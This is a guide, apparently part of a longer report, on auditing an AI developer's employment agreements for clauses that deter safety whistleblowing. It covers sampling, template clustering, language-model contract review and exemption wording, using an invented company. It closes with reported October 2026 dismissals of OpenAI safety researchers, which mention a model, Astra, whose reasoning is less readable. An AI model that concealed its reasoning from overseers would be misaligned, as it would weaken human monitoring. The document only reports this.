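Financial auditors face the same problem when a client gives them a list. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, addresses it in a standard called *AS 1105*. Under that standard, an auditor who relies on a company's own information should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. Asking staff isn't enough by itself. The standard doesn't bind someone reviewing employment contracts, but the reasoning applies just as well.

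The reviewer should start from the people who left and look for what each of them signed, because reading the agreements in the folder won't reveal the ones that are missing. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a company never recorded, for example, an auditor might start from its shipping documents.

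Auditors often neglect this step. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles cited insufficient testing of accuracy and completeness. A comment form is the notice in which inspectors first tell an audit firm about a deficiency, so the figure is not a share of all audits.

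The payroll department's list of leavers needs a test of its own. Suppose Northmoor's payroll had 600 people in January 2023, another 1,350 joined by June 2026, and the list shows 412 departures. The payroll for the end of June should then contain 1,538 people. If it contains 1,530, the list may be missing eight leavers. The auditor then compares the list with other records, because each has different gaps:

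| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Employees who left without signing anything | Contractors and agency staff |
| Equity ledger, the record of who holds which units | Cancellations, repurchases and sales, including those years after someone left | People without equity |
| Severance and settlement payments | Deals that never reached the personnel department | Agreements with no cash payment, like OpenAI's General Release |
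| E-signature logs | Agreements that the company sent but nobody signed, and replaced drafts | Paper agreements |
| Outside lawyers' files | Negotiated wording, and the dates when templates changed | Routine agreements that the company handled itself |

Account records can help with contractors, since someone in Lucia's position loses her login when she leaves, whoever paid her.

An e-signature log may come from an outside provider, but the auditor often receives it as a file the company has exported. Someone at the company could have filtered it first, perhaps without bad intent. Under a new paragraph of AS 1105, auditors should find out how the company received and handled such information, and test either whether the company changed it or the controls over it. The paragraph applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). For a contract review,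 the simplest precaution is to watch an administrator export the log without filters.

An outside administrator's equity ledger needs checking too. PCAOB inspectors criticised auditors who had used data from a benefit plan's record keeper without testing whether it was accurate and complete. The auditor could compare the ledger's total number of units with the total in the company's accounts, then trace some grants to the original notices.

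Former employees can supply their own copies of what they signed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. Comparing a few of these copies with the company's files would show whether the text matches, although the people who volunteer them may not be typical of former employees.

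### 412 departures and 400 agreements

In this invented example, Northmoor's payroll shows 412 departures, and the personnel department produces 400 signed separation agreements. The auditor matches the agreements to people, because if one leaver had signed two, the 400 agreements would cover only 399 people. Each agreement belongs to a different leaver, so 12 leavers have none.

She looks for those 12 in the other records:

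- **Three reached settlements after disputes.** The payments led her to an outside law firm, which has the signed agreements. She adds them to the population.
- **Two worked for the British company and signed on paper.** She finds their agreements in a filing cabinet in London and adds them too.
- **Two never left the group.** They moved from one Northmoor company to another, and payroll recorded the transfer as a departure. She removes them from the list of leavers.
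- **Two received no offer.** They left within months of joining, before any equity had vested. The e-signature log shows that Northmoor sent them nothing, and both confirm this.
- **Two refused to sign.** The log shows that they opened the agreement and let it expire.
- **One signed an agreement that nobody can find.** The log records her signature, but the file is missing.

The corrected total is 410 departures. The auditor has 405 signed agreements and knows of one more that is missing. Two people refused to sign, and two were not offered an agreement.

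Ignoring the 12 unmatched people would have been a mistake, even though they were only about 3% of the original list, because their records were missing for reasons that affect what the agreements contain. The three settlements are the most likely to have unusual terms, since they followed disputes. A small missing amount may not change the result of a financial audit, but one settlement with a safety researcher could matter more than hundreds of routine agreements with other staff. AS 2315 requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection, and these agreements would have had none if left out, however many of the 400 the auditor read.

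She asks the e-signature provider and the former employee for a copy of the missing agreement. If neither has one, under PCAOB guidance on testing controls she would ordinarily count it as a deviation, meaning a failure of the procedure under test. That is fair if she is testing whether Northmoor keeps its agreements, but it doesn't prove that the missing agreement contained a deterrent clause. She should report it as missing and say which version Northmoor was using that month.

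### What a refusal shows

The auditor should also collect the agreements that the two people refused to sign, along with any emails about them. These agreements are easy to overlook because there is no signed copy. Under *McLaren Macomb*, offering an agreement can be unlawful even if nobody signs it.

A refusal also lets the auditor see how the company treats someone who won't sign. She can check in the equity ledger whether Northmoor cancelled the person's units or left them out of the next tender offer. If it did, she has evidence that the threat was real. Like Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, the two who refused are also free of the separation agreement's secrecy clause, although their earlier nondisclosure promises still apply.

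She should ask why the two people refused before drawing conclusions. One might have objected to the nondisparagement clause, while the other wanted more severance pay or planned to sue over a bonus. Two refusals out of 408 offers also wouldn't show that the terms were acceptable, because almost everyone might sign an agreement they disliked if refusing could cost them $1 million.

Requests to change the wording are useful evidence for the same reason, even if the person eventually signed. Practical Law describes a 2016 settlement in which a company paid $1.4 million over a ban on voluntarily contacting government agencies and a retaliation charge. Several employees had already asked the company to modify the ban. An auditor who collected only final agreements would miss such requests.

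### When the company withholds documents

Northmoor's lawyers may say that their files are privileged. Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, so it can cover an email of advice about a clause. It doesn't ordinarily cover the signed agreement, because the company has already shared that with the employee. The auditor should ask for the agreements but not the lawyers' advice, since Northmoor could lose its privilege by showing the advice to an outsider. If the lawyers still withhold documents, she should ask for a list giving each one's date, author, recipients and the reason for withholding it. An independent lawyer can review the disputed ones.

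A settlement may describe someone's illness or a harassment complaint, and British and EU data protection law restricts how Northmoor can share such details. Northmoor can replace names with codes if it uses the same code for each person in the payroll list, the equity ledger and the agreements. The auditor needed consistent codes to match the 412 departures. Northmoor can also black out medical details but should leave the clauses and dates readable. Because someone could black out an awkward clause too, the auditor should compare several copies with the originals at Northmoor's office.

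Some agreements forbid employees to reveal that the agreements exist. If only the employee promised secrecy, Northmoor can release her from that promise, and it should write to all former staff to say that they may show their agreements to the auditor. Until it does, the auditor shouldn't ask them to risk a breach. If Northmoor promised secrecy too, it needs the employee's consent to disclose the agreement. While it seeks that consent, its lawyers may be able to tell the auditor how many such agreements there are and provide the wording of their standard clauses, without names. The auditor can check the number against payment records.

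Managers may also offer a selection of "representative" agreements to save time. The selection can help an auditor learn how the company's documents work, but she can't draw conclusions from it about the other agreements, because she doesn't know how the managers chose it. She should run the searches herself or watch someone run them, then pick a sample from the complete list.

If managers still refuse, she should go to the board. The accounting firm Plante Moran (2024) says directors should ask whether restrictions on scope, access or resources are limiting their internal auditors. The advisory firm Baker Tilly explains that under the profession's 2024 standards, internal auditors tell the board about any limits on scope that they can't resolve.

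Any limit that remains belongs in the report, next to the conclusion it affects. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) offer a good model in their rule for auditors who can't meet a requirement. They must describe the circumstance, the alternative actions they took, the impact and the rationale. If Northmoor had withheld the three settlements, the auditor might write:

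Northmoor did not let us read three settlements with former employees because it had promised to keep them secret and did not have the employees' consent to share them. Its law firm confirmed the dates and told us that all three contain nondisparagement clauses. We accepted the firm's account because we had no other lawful way to learn the terms, but we still do not know whether the clauses allow safety reports. A fourth agreement is missing. Our findings therefore cover 402 of the 406 signed separation agreements that we know of.

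She couldn't then write that Northmoor's separation agreements contain no deterrent clauses, even if all 402 were faultless. If Northmoor had withheld every settlement without a good reason, she should give no conclusion about settlements and tell the board that managers had blocked the work.

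## Deciding how many agreements to read, and which

Northmoor's auditor now has 405 signed separation agreements. She should read in full the five that were missing from the personnel department's files, since they didn't go through the usual system. She has to decide whether to read all of the other 400 or read some and draw a conclusion about the rest.

Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, AS 2315, an auditor must examine everything unless the cost and time of doing so justify accepting some uncertainty, given the harm a wrong conclusion could do. Reading 400 agreements at half an hour each would take one person 200 hours, or about five weeks, which a large AI developer can afford. The Irish edition of the international sampling standard, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), also says that sampling may be inefficient for small populations.

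Reading everything is therefore a sensible default for separation agreements, but it's harder to justify for documents that every employee signs. Northmoor has employed 1,950 people since the start of 2023, so reading one nondisclosure agreement for each would take nearly 1,000 hours. Most of these agreements are copies of a few forms, though, so an auditor can save a lot of time before she resorts to random sampling.

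### Grouping agreements by template

*Template clustering* means sorting the agreements into groups of near-identical texts, reading each group's template in full, and then examining every deviation from it. The auditor first converts the files to text and replaces names, dates and sums of money with blanks, so that these don't make every agreement look different. She keeps a table of what she removed, because otherwise an agreement that gave an employee seven days to sign would look the same as one that gave 21.

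Software then compares the texts. Suppose it finds the following among Northmoor's 400 agreements (the figures are invented):

| Result of the comparison | Agreements | What the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to one of 12 templates | 340 | The 12 templates, in full |
| One or more changes to a template | 46 | Every change, next to the clause it affects |
| No close match | 14 | All 14, in full |

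She covers the wording of all 400 agreements by reading 26 complete texts and the changes in 46 others. She can't skip either the templates or the changes because both can introduce void clauses, as Pauschert notes in a thesis on German employment contracts.

The auditor shouldn't let the software ignore small differences. If someone deleted the one sentence that lets a departing employee report to the SEC, the agreement might still be 99% identical to its template. Rewording is harder to handle, because a simple comparison will mark a whole paragraph as changed even if its meaning is the same. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a way to compare meaning with a language model. The model splits the template into its main ideas and checks whether the contract contains each one, which could reveal a missing carve-out. It can then check each contract clause against the template,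 which could reveal an added restriction.

Clustering can miss terms because a bad scan may drop a line, and a promise in a side letter or an email won't be in the agreement at all. The auditor therefore needs to open some complete files, including the correspondence and payment records, and she can use sampling to decide how many.

### How large a random sample has to be

The size of a discovery sample depends on the fault rate the auditor wouldn't want to miss and on how confident she wants to be of finding at least one fault.

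Call the share of faulty agreements *f* and the confidence she wants *c*. An agreement picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *f*. If the population is very large, this hardly changes from one pick to the next, so the chance that all *n* agreements in the sample are sound is (1 − *f*)^*n*. She wants that chance to be no more than 1 − *c*:

(1 − *f*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *c*

Taking logarithms gives the sample size. The inequality reverses because ln(1 − *f*) is negative:

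*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *f*)

For 95% confidence and a fault rate of 5%, the required sample size is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4, so the reviewer reads 59 agreements. For a fault rate of 1%, she reads 299. In a similar example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% rate and finds no faults in a sample of 60 may conclude that the risk of the true rate being higher is acceptably low.

The formula overstates the work for a population as small as 400, because each sound agreement she reads makes the remaining ones more likely to be faulty. The exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If *D* of *N* agreements are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* misses all of them is:

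C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

Suppose eight of the 400 agreements are faulty and the auditor reads 124, leaving 276 unread. The first faulty agreement has a 276/400 chance of being unread. If it is, the second has a 275/399 chance, and so on down to 269/393 for the eighth. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a 4.98% chance that she misses all eight. If she read 123, the chance would be 5.12%, so 124 is the smallest sample that gives her 95% confidence of reading at least one faulty agreement.

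| Faulty agreements among 400 | Fault rate | Sample from the large-population formula | Sample from the exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 59 | 55 |
| 8 | 2% | 149 | 124 |
| 4 | 1% | 299 | 211 |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1,197 | 380 |

The last row matters most for this kind of audit. If only one agreement is faulty, her chance of finding it equals the share of agreements she reads. She would need to read 380 of the 400 to have a 95% chance, so she might as well read them all.

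Random samples are therefore good for checking the routine use of templates. If 150 of the 400 agreements came from a template with an award waiver, a random sample of ten would have a better than 99% chance of including one. But if only a single negotiated settlement contained the waiver, a sample of 59 would have only a 15% chance of including it. The auditor has to search specifically for rare agreements like this and read them all.

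### A plan for the 400 agreements

AS 2315 lets an auditor combine full reading with sampling. She should examine every item for which she can't justify the risk of sampling, and sample only from the rest. She can also divide a population into groups with something in common, called *strata*, and treat each group differently.

For Northmoor, the auditor chooses four groups to read in full. In this invented plan, she counts each person only once, in the first group that applies:

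| Group | Agreements | To read |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security staff | 46 | 46 |
| Other senior leavers | 14 | 14 |
| Others who had raised concerns | 9 | 9 |
| Others with unusually large payments | 11 | 11 |
| Everyone else | 320 | 54, at random |
| **Total** | **400** | **134** |

She should define the first group by people's duties, as SB 53 does for covered employees. Senior staff who leave often have lawyers who negotiate changes to their agreements. To find unusually large payments, she can compare each payment with the amount given by the company's normal severance formula. The company may have paid the excess in return for an extra promise from the employee.

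People who had raised concerns are the hardest group to identify, and a list of their names is sensitive. Whoever runs the reporting channel could add those names to the full-reading list without marking them, so the auditor reads the right agreements without learning who complained. The auditor should also ask managers and former staff about concerns that people raised informally, since the reporting channel would have no record of them.

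The exact formula gives a sample of 54 agreements, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty agreement if 16 or more of the 320 (5%) are faulty. She could choose a stricter rate, but she has less need to because she will already have read all the templates and the agreements most likely to contain unusual terms.

This plan includes every safety researcher's agreement. A simple random sample of 134 agreements would take just as long to read but would have only a one-in-three chance of including any particular safety researcher's.

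The auditor also has to draw conclusions about each stratum separately. Under IAASA's standard, she can project results from a sample within one stratum only to that stratum, so 54 clean agreements from the general staff are no evidence about the security team. The same problem arises if someone later asks her about a smaller group. If 40 of the 320 leavers worked in Britain, for example, she would have to read 31 of their agreements to make the same 5% claim about them alone.

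### When the sample contains a fault, and when it doesn't

If one of the 54 agreements requires the former employee to tell Northmoor about any contact from a regulator, discovery sampling has served its purpose, and the auditor's next task is to find out how the clause got into the agreement.

If the clause came from a template, she can count everyone who signed that template instead of estimating. If someone added it to this agreement, she should look for what the agreement has in common with others. Under IAASA's standard, an auditor who notices a common feature, such as a location or period, may identify every item that shares it and test them all. For example, if an outside law firm drafted the clause and handled 23 other exits, she should read all 23 of those agreements. If she can't find any explanation, she should read the 266 agreements that the plan left out.

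Northmoor's managers may tell her that the fault was a one-off. Auditors call a fault an *anomaly* if it is demonstrably unrepresentative of the population, and IAASA's standard allows this conclusion only in "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do extra work to become highly certain that the fault doesn't affect the rest of the population, so a manager's assurance isn't enough.

The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds two or more faults in a sample of 60 may conclude that there is too high a risk that the true rate is above a tolerable rate of 5%, even though two faults in 60 is only 3.3%. If exactly 5% of a large population were faulty, a sample of 60 would still contain two faults or fewer about 42% of the time.

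Finding no faults in the 54 agreements doesn't mean that there are none among the 320. As many as 15 could be faulty without contradicting the auditor's 5% claim, and if there were only one, she would have had a 17% chance of finding it. Nor does "95% confidence" mean a 95% probability that every agreement is sound. It means that if at least 16 were faulty, a sample of this size would have found one at least 95% of the time. She could write:

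> We read 54 of these 320 agreements, chosen at random, and found no deterrent clause. If 16 or more of the 320 had contained one, we would very probably have found at least one of them. We could have missed a smaller number.

### When the list is wrong

All these figures assume that the list from which the auditor draws her sample, called the *sampling frame*, includes every agreement. Suppose eight of the 400 agreements are faulty, but the list omits 20 that people signed on paper, including six of the faulty ones. The auditor draws 124 of the 380 agreements on the list and believes she has a 95% chance of finding a faulty one. Her real chance is about 55%. If all eight were among the missing 20, it would be zero.

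The way she picks from a complete list can also introduce bias. She should number the agreements and use a random number generator. Picking them casually by hand, which auditors call haphazard selection, isn't suitable for statistical sampling under IAASA's standard, and neither is taking a block, such as everyone who left in May. Taking every tenth agreement can work unless the list has a matching pattern. For example, if personnel staff file agreements in sets of ten, with one from each department in the same order, every tenth agreement will come from the same department.

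In August 2026, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board proposed revising three standards, which do not include ISA 530 (IAASB, 2026). The proposals do affect the quality of lists, however. Auditors now only have to consider whether information is reliable, but under the proposals they would have to evaluate this, with attributes such as completeness and absence of bias in mind, according to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions.

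### What language models miss in contracts

The auditor could also ask a language model to read all 400 agreements and flag suspicious clauses, and cost is rarely an obstacle. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated in *ContractEval* that running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a test of 4,128 questions about 102 commercial contracts would cost about $50. The contracts came from CUAD, a collection that researchers released in 2021 with annotations by specially trained law students. One of CUAD's 41 question types is about whether a party must not disparage the other.

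Liu and colleagues gave 19 models each contract in full and told them to copy out the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". When there was a relevant clause, the four proprietary models wrongly answered "no related clause" between 1.1% and 7.2% of the time, and the worst open-source model did so 30.6% of the time. An auditor with confidential settlements may have to trade accuracy for privacy, because open-source models can run on a law firm's own computers but were mostly less reliable.

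Even the low rates make the models look better than they are. The researchers also scored whether a model's answer covered all the text that the annotators had marked. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this for only about 70% of the clauses. A carve-out could easily be in the part that a model leaves out, so the auditor should use the model's answer to find the clause and then read the original. GPT-4.1 mini, which had the best overall score, scored near zero on some rare types of clause, such as joint ownership of intellectual property. Models might also do badly on award waivers that never mention awards, like Monolith's.

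A low miss rate isn't enough by itself, either. One small model, Gemma 3 4B, never wrongly answered that there was no clause, but its other scores imply that it reported clauses in most cases where there weren't any.

Finding a clause is easier than judging it. *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas and Matthes, 2025) tested models on 891 clauses that lawyers had classified as valid, unfair or void. Without any legal material, GPT-4o correctly identified only 27% of the void clauses. It identified 37% when given the full text of the relevant laws and rulings, and 80% when given 24 short rules that two lawyers had written.

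| Model and legal material | Share of void clauses found | Share of "void" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, full laws and rulings | 37% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, lawyers' rules | 80% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, none | 91% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, lawyers' rules | 98% | 51% |

DeepSeek-R1's last result may be the most attractive to an auditor. The model would have flagged roughly 215 of the 891 clauses and missed about two of the 112 void ones. About half the flags would have been false alarms, but each would take only a few minutes to read, and a missed clause could stay in force for years. Wardas and Matthes suspect that the model tended to view every clause critically, which would explain why it flagged so many even without the rules.

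An auditor should therefore give the model short written rules based on her criteria, such as "flag any duty to tell the company about contact with a government agency". Her results will probably still be worse than these, because the two lawyers wrote their rules by grouping the void clauses in the same dataset used for the test. Every void clause in the test therefore had a rule that fitted it, which a new kind of deterrent clause would lack.

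The models were also poor at recognising clauses that were unfair but not void. With the lawyers' rules, GPT-4o found 30% of them, and only a fifth of its "unfair" verdicts were right. This is a serious weakness here, because many of the clauses an auditor wants to find will be lawful but still discourage staff from reporting concerns.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026) used the same German contracts to compare GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before they answer. The older GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and more reasoning made the results worse because the models became too critical of ambiguous terms. An auditor who prefers false alarms to misses may tolerate that, but the combined score doesn't show how many void clauses each model missed. *LLMs for Clause Rectification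 in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) found that reasoning models were better at rewriting faulty clauses but less precise at detecting them. Wardas advises against choosing a model by its general ranking. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so an auditor should test whichever one she plans to use.

### Measuring a model's miss rate

The auditor can estimate the model's miss rate from the 134 agreements she is reading anyway. Two people should read them separately before either sees the model's flags, because people miss clauses too. Suppose they find ten deterrent clauses and the model flagged nine of them. Its miss rate looks like 10%, but with so few clauses the true rate could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence.

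To get a better measurement, she can plant more faulty clauses in copies of sound agreements, using wording from SEC orders and some of her own. The discovery sampling formula works here too, with misses in place of faults. If the model finds all of 59 planted clauses, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of clauses like those. It may still miss a larger share of unfamiliar clauses. If Northmoor offers its own model for the review, the company shouldn't see the planted clauses beforehand.

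The reviewer should check which error rate a model's supplier is quoting. Suppose ten of the 400 agreements are faulty, and the model clears 340 agreements, including three of the faulty ones. The supplier can truthfully say that fewer than 1% of the cleared agreements are faulty, even though the model missed 30% of the faulty agreements. A random check of 60 cleared agreements would have only a 44% chance of finding any of those three.

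Professional guidance on these tools is only beginning to appear. ISCA's *International News* reports that on 11 November 2026 the international board published the first of four guides on quality management for AI-enabled tools in audits.

Until a model has a good record on contracts like Northmoor's, the auditor should still read all 80 agreements that she planned to read in full, even if the model finds nothing in them. The model is more useful for the 266 agreements she would otherwise leave unread. She can read any that it flags, and if it misses a clause, she is no worse off than she would be without it, provided she doesn't count the unflagged agreements as read.

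## Testing whether a clause leaves room for safety disclosures

Once the auditor has found a restrictive clause, she has to work out what an employee could still report under it, which can be almost nothing even when the clause looks generous. To do this, she usually has to read the clause together with an exemption several pages away, and sometimes with a different document.

### Six things to find

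The 2025 version of Northmoor's confidentiality agreement, which is invented like the company's other documents, contains these sentences in three different places:

> 1.3 "Confidential Information" means all non-public information about the Company's models, research, staff or security.
>
> 4.1 Employee will not disclose Confidential Information to anyone except colleagues who need it for their work.
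>
> 4.2 This duty continues after employment ends.
>
> 4.5 Nothing in this section 4 prevents Employee from reporting a violation of law to a government agency, provided that Employee first gives the Legal Department five days' written notice.
>
> 12.1 This Agreement prevails over any Company policy.

The auditor looks for six things and copies out the words that settle each one.

1. **The restriction.** Section 4.1 forbids staff to "disclose". Other agreements forbid them to discuss, use or criticise something, so the verb matters.
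2. **The definition of confidential information.** Here it is "all non-public information". A definition limited to documents marked confidential would leave out what Ines heard in a meeting.
3. **The duration.** Section 4.2 has no end date. The exemption needs to last as long as the restriction, and one that protects "current employees" would not.
4. **The exemption.** Section 4.5 covers one subject (a violation of law), one kind of recipient (a government agency) and one set of restrictions (section 4). A disclosure has to fit all three.
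5. **Any condition on the exemption.** Here "provided that" introduces it. The notice gives Northmoor's lawyers Ines's name and five days to act before the agency hears from her. Conditions can also hide in phrases such as "with approval" or "after using internal procedures".
6. **The document that prevails.** Under section 12.1, a more generous handbook wouldn't help Ines.

So the only disclosure Ines may make outside the company is to report a violation of law to a government agency, and she must warn the Legal Department first. The SEC has penalised a similar notice condition.

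### The disclosure grid

It is easier to judge an exemption by trying specific disclosures on it. The grid below uses two:

- **Deceived investors.** Northmoor told investors that a model had passed a safety test it failed.
- **Lawful danger.** Northmoor lawfully released a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.

Ines could take either one to any of eight recipients. One is a government institute that tests AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Another is an outside safety evaluator whom Northmoor has invited to work in its offices. In each case she volunteers the information without having received a legal demand for it.

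Now suppose that section 4.1 stays the same but Northmoor replaces section 4.5 with one of three exemptions.

*Required by law:*

> ... except as required by law.

*Legal violations only:*

> Employee may report a possible violation of law to the government agency responsible for enforcing that law.

*Broad exemption:*

> Employee may give the Securities and Exchange Commission, a state attorney general, a government AI institute or any other government body information about a possible violation of law, or about a serious danger to the public, whether or not it breaks the law. Employee need not notify the Company and may keep any award.

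For each cell, the auditor records whether the contract allows the disclosure, forbids it or leaves it unclear, along with the words that decide the matter.

| Recipient | Required by law (either disclosure) | Legal violations only (deceived investors) | Legal violations only (lawful danger) | Broad exemption (either disclosure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" |
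| State attorney general | Forbidden: "required" | Unclear: "responsible for enforcing" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Allowed: "a state attorney general" |
| SEC | Forbidden: "required" | Allowed: "responsible for enforcing" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Allowed: "Securities and Exchange Commission" |
| Government AI institute | Forbidden: "required" | Forbidden: "responsible for enforcing" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Allowed: "a government AI institute" |
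| Legislator | Forbidden: "required" | Forbidden: "government agency" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Unclear: "government body" |
| Her own lawyer | Forbidden: "required" | Forbidden: "government agency" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Forbidden: "government body" |
| Outside safety evaluator | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" | Unclear: "colleagues who need it" |
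| Journalist | Forbidden: "required" | Forbidden: "government agency" | Forbidden: "violation of law" | Forbidden: "government body" |

Pairing two disclosures with eight recipients gives 16 combinations. The phrase "except as required by law" clearly allows none of them, the exemption for legal violations allows one, and the broad exemption allows six.

Even the broad exemption has gaps. An outside director might not count as a "colleague" who needs the test result for their work, although the board is supposed to supervise the managers Ines wants to report. Ines also can't show the result to her lawyer, which makes it hard to get advice on what the clause allows. Northmoor probably didn't intend either restriction, and it could remove both by adding a few words.

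The exemption for legal violations is flawed in a less obvious way, since Ines can use it only if she knows which agency enforces the law in question. The SEC clearly handles cases of misleading investors, but she might need a lawyer to tell her whether a state attorney general could also act.

The marks describe only the contract's wording. Where a statute overrides the contract, as SB 53 would for some of Ines's reports to California's Attorney General, the auditor notes this beside the cell but doesn't change the mark. A "forbidden" mark leads to a finding only if the ban conflicts with a law, a promise or some other criterion. Northmoor may, for example, have a good reason to keep an unreleased model's test results from journalists.

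Two people should fill in the grid separately, and any cell they disagree on counts as unclear. It also helps to have several safety researchers at the company fill in blank grids. If the legal department marks a cell "allowed" and most of the researchers mark it "forbidden", the clause is deterring people, whatever the lawyers meant.

### Rewriting the weakest exemption

"Except as required by law" needs replacing altogether. A developer could use this instead:

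> (a) No Company agreement or policy, including this Agreement, prevents or penalises a Safety Report. (b) A Safety Report is a disclosure of information that Employee reasonably believes shows a possible violation of law, or a serious danger to the public whether or not it breaks the law. (c) Employee may make a Safety Report to a director of the Company; any government agency, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, a state attorney general and a government AI institute; a legislator or legislative committee; Employee's own lawyer; or a safety evaluator under contract with the Company. (d) Employee needs no permission to make a Safety Report and need not tell the Company before or after making it. (e) Employee keeps any whistleblower award and all pay and equity already earned. (f) A Safety Report may include Confidential Information, but not model weights, passwords or customers'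 personal data. Details of model architecture may go only to a government agency or Employee's own lawyer. (g) These rights continue after employment ends. The Company will repeat them in any later agreement that restricts what Employee may say.

Paragraph (a) extends the exemption beyond the sentence that contains it, so it also covers nondisparagement promises and handbook rules. Paragraph (b) requires a reasonable belief instead of a legal duty to speak, so Ines can report voluntarily, even if she turns out to be wrong. It also covers dangers that break no law. Paragraph (c) names directors, lawyers, legislators and evaluators, which settles their cells in the table.

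Paragraphs (d) and (e) deal with notice and money. Paragraph (f) is for the company's benefit, and (g) prevents Ines from losing her rights when she signs another document. With this wording, 14 of the 16 combinations become "allowed", all except the two disclosures to a journalist. A developer that accepted the fourth "Right to Warn" principle would have to allow those too once other processes had failed.

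Some of this wording has precedents. Lawyers on the blog Regulatory and Compliance collected exemptions that the SEC has cited with approval in its settlements. One applies to "this policy or any other Company policy or agreement" and protects reports "with or without prior notice to the Company". Another preserves the right to recover an award. Under a third, employees who give confidential information to government agencies do not owe "liquidated damages or other financial penalties", which are sums a contract makes them pay for a breach.

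Copying these examples wouldn't be enough at an AI developer, because the SEC approved them for reports about violations of law. The only one that might cover more also protects "other disclosures protected by applicable whistleblower statutes". For Ines, those statutes would now include SB 53, but she would have to know that law and its limits to realise that the wording covers a danger that breaks no law, whereas paragraph (b) states this explicitly.

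### When documents conflict

A good exemption can still fail because it is in the wrong document, covers the wrong promise or has expired.

Suppose Northmoor's handbook promises that staff may take safety concerns to any public authority, but the contract has no exemption and overrides company policies. A court might hold Northmoor to the handbook, but Ines can't be sure it would, and Northmoor could change the handbook at any time. The auditor should therefore mark the affected cells "unclear" at best. Regulatory and Compliance describes an SEC case with a similar conflict. The company's code of conduct let employees report possible violations to the government, but its compliance manual and training material forbade them to contact a regulator without prior approval. The SEC alleged a violation despite the permissive code.

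Other exemptions cover nondisclosure but not nondisparagement. Section 4.5 begins "Nothing in this section 4", so it doesn't affect a ban on criticism in, say, section 7. Suppose Ines tells an agency that managers saw a failed test, hid it from investors and released the model to beat a competitor. Section 4.5 may permit her to reveal the test, but her report also harms the managers' reputation, which could breach the ban on criticism. Northmoor probably wouldn't sue her for that, because it would look terrible, but section 4.5 wouldn't protect her if it did.

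The auditor should therefore fill in a separate grid for each restriction. For a ban on criticism, like the one in Google DeepMind's British contracts, she should add a third disclosure, an opinion based only on published facts.

Later agreements cause the least visible failures. Imagine that Ines signed the model exemption without paragraph (g) in 2025. On 12 June 2026, her last day, she signs a separation agreement that repeats her duty of confidentiality, leaves out the exemption, and adds:

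> This is the entire agreement between the parties and replaces all earlier agreements.

A separation agreement that replaces an employee's confidentiality agreement can remove its exemption for safety disclosures without mentioning it. If the exemption had allowed her to write to the state attorney general about a dangerous model, her contract can forbid it once she signs. Other separation agreements keep the older confidentiality agreement in force. The exemption then survives, but it may be unclear whether it covers promises in the new document.

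To catch this, the auditor arranges each person's documents in the order they were signed and fills in the grid using the terms in force as of the latest one. If two documents conflict and neither settles which prevails, she should ask a lawyer who knows the contract's governing law, and mark the cell "unclear" if the lawyer is unsure.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

It is especially hard to tell from a contract whether staff may contact outside evaluators, because permission may come from a manager or a project plan. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (date from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The company and the researchers disagree about why.

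During the summer, two of the three had dealt with outside safety researchers as part of their work. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni was promoting a proposal that AI companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

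On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, the company fired them in simultaneous meetings.

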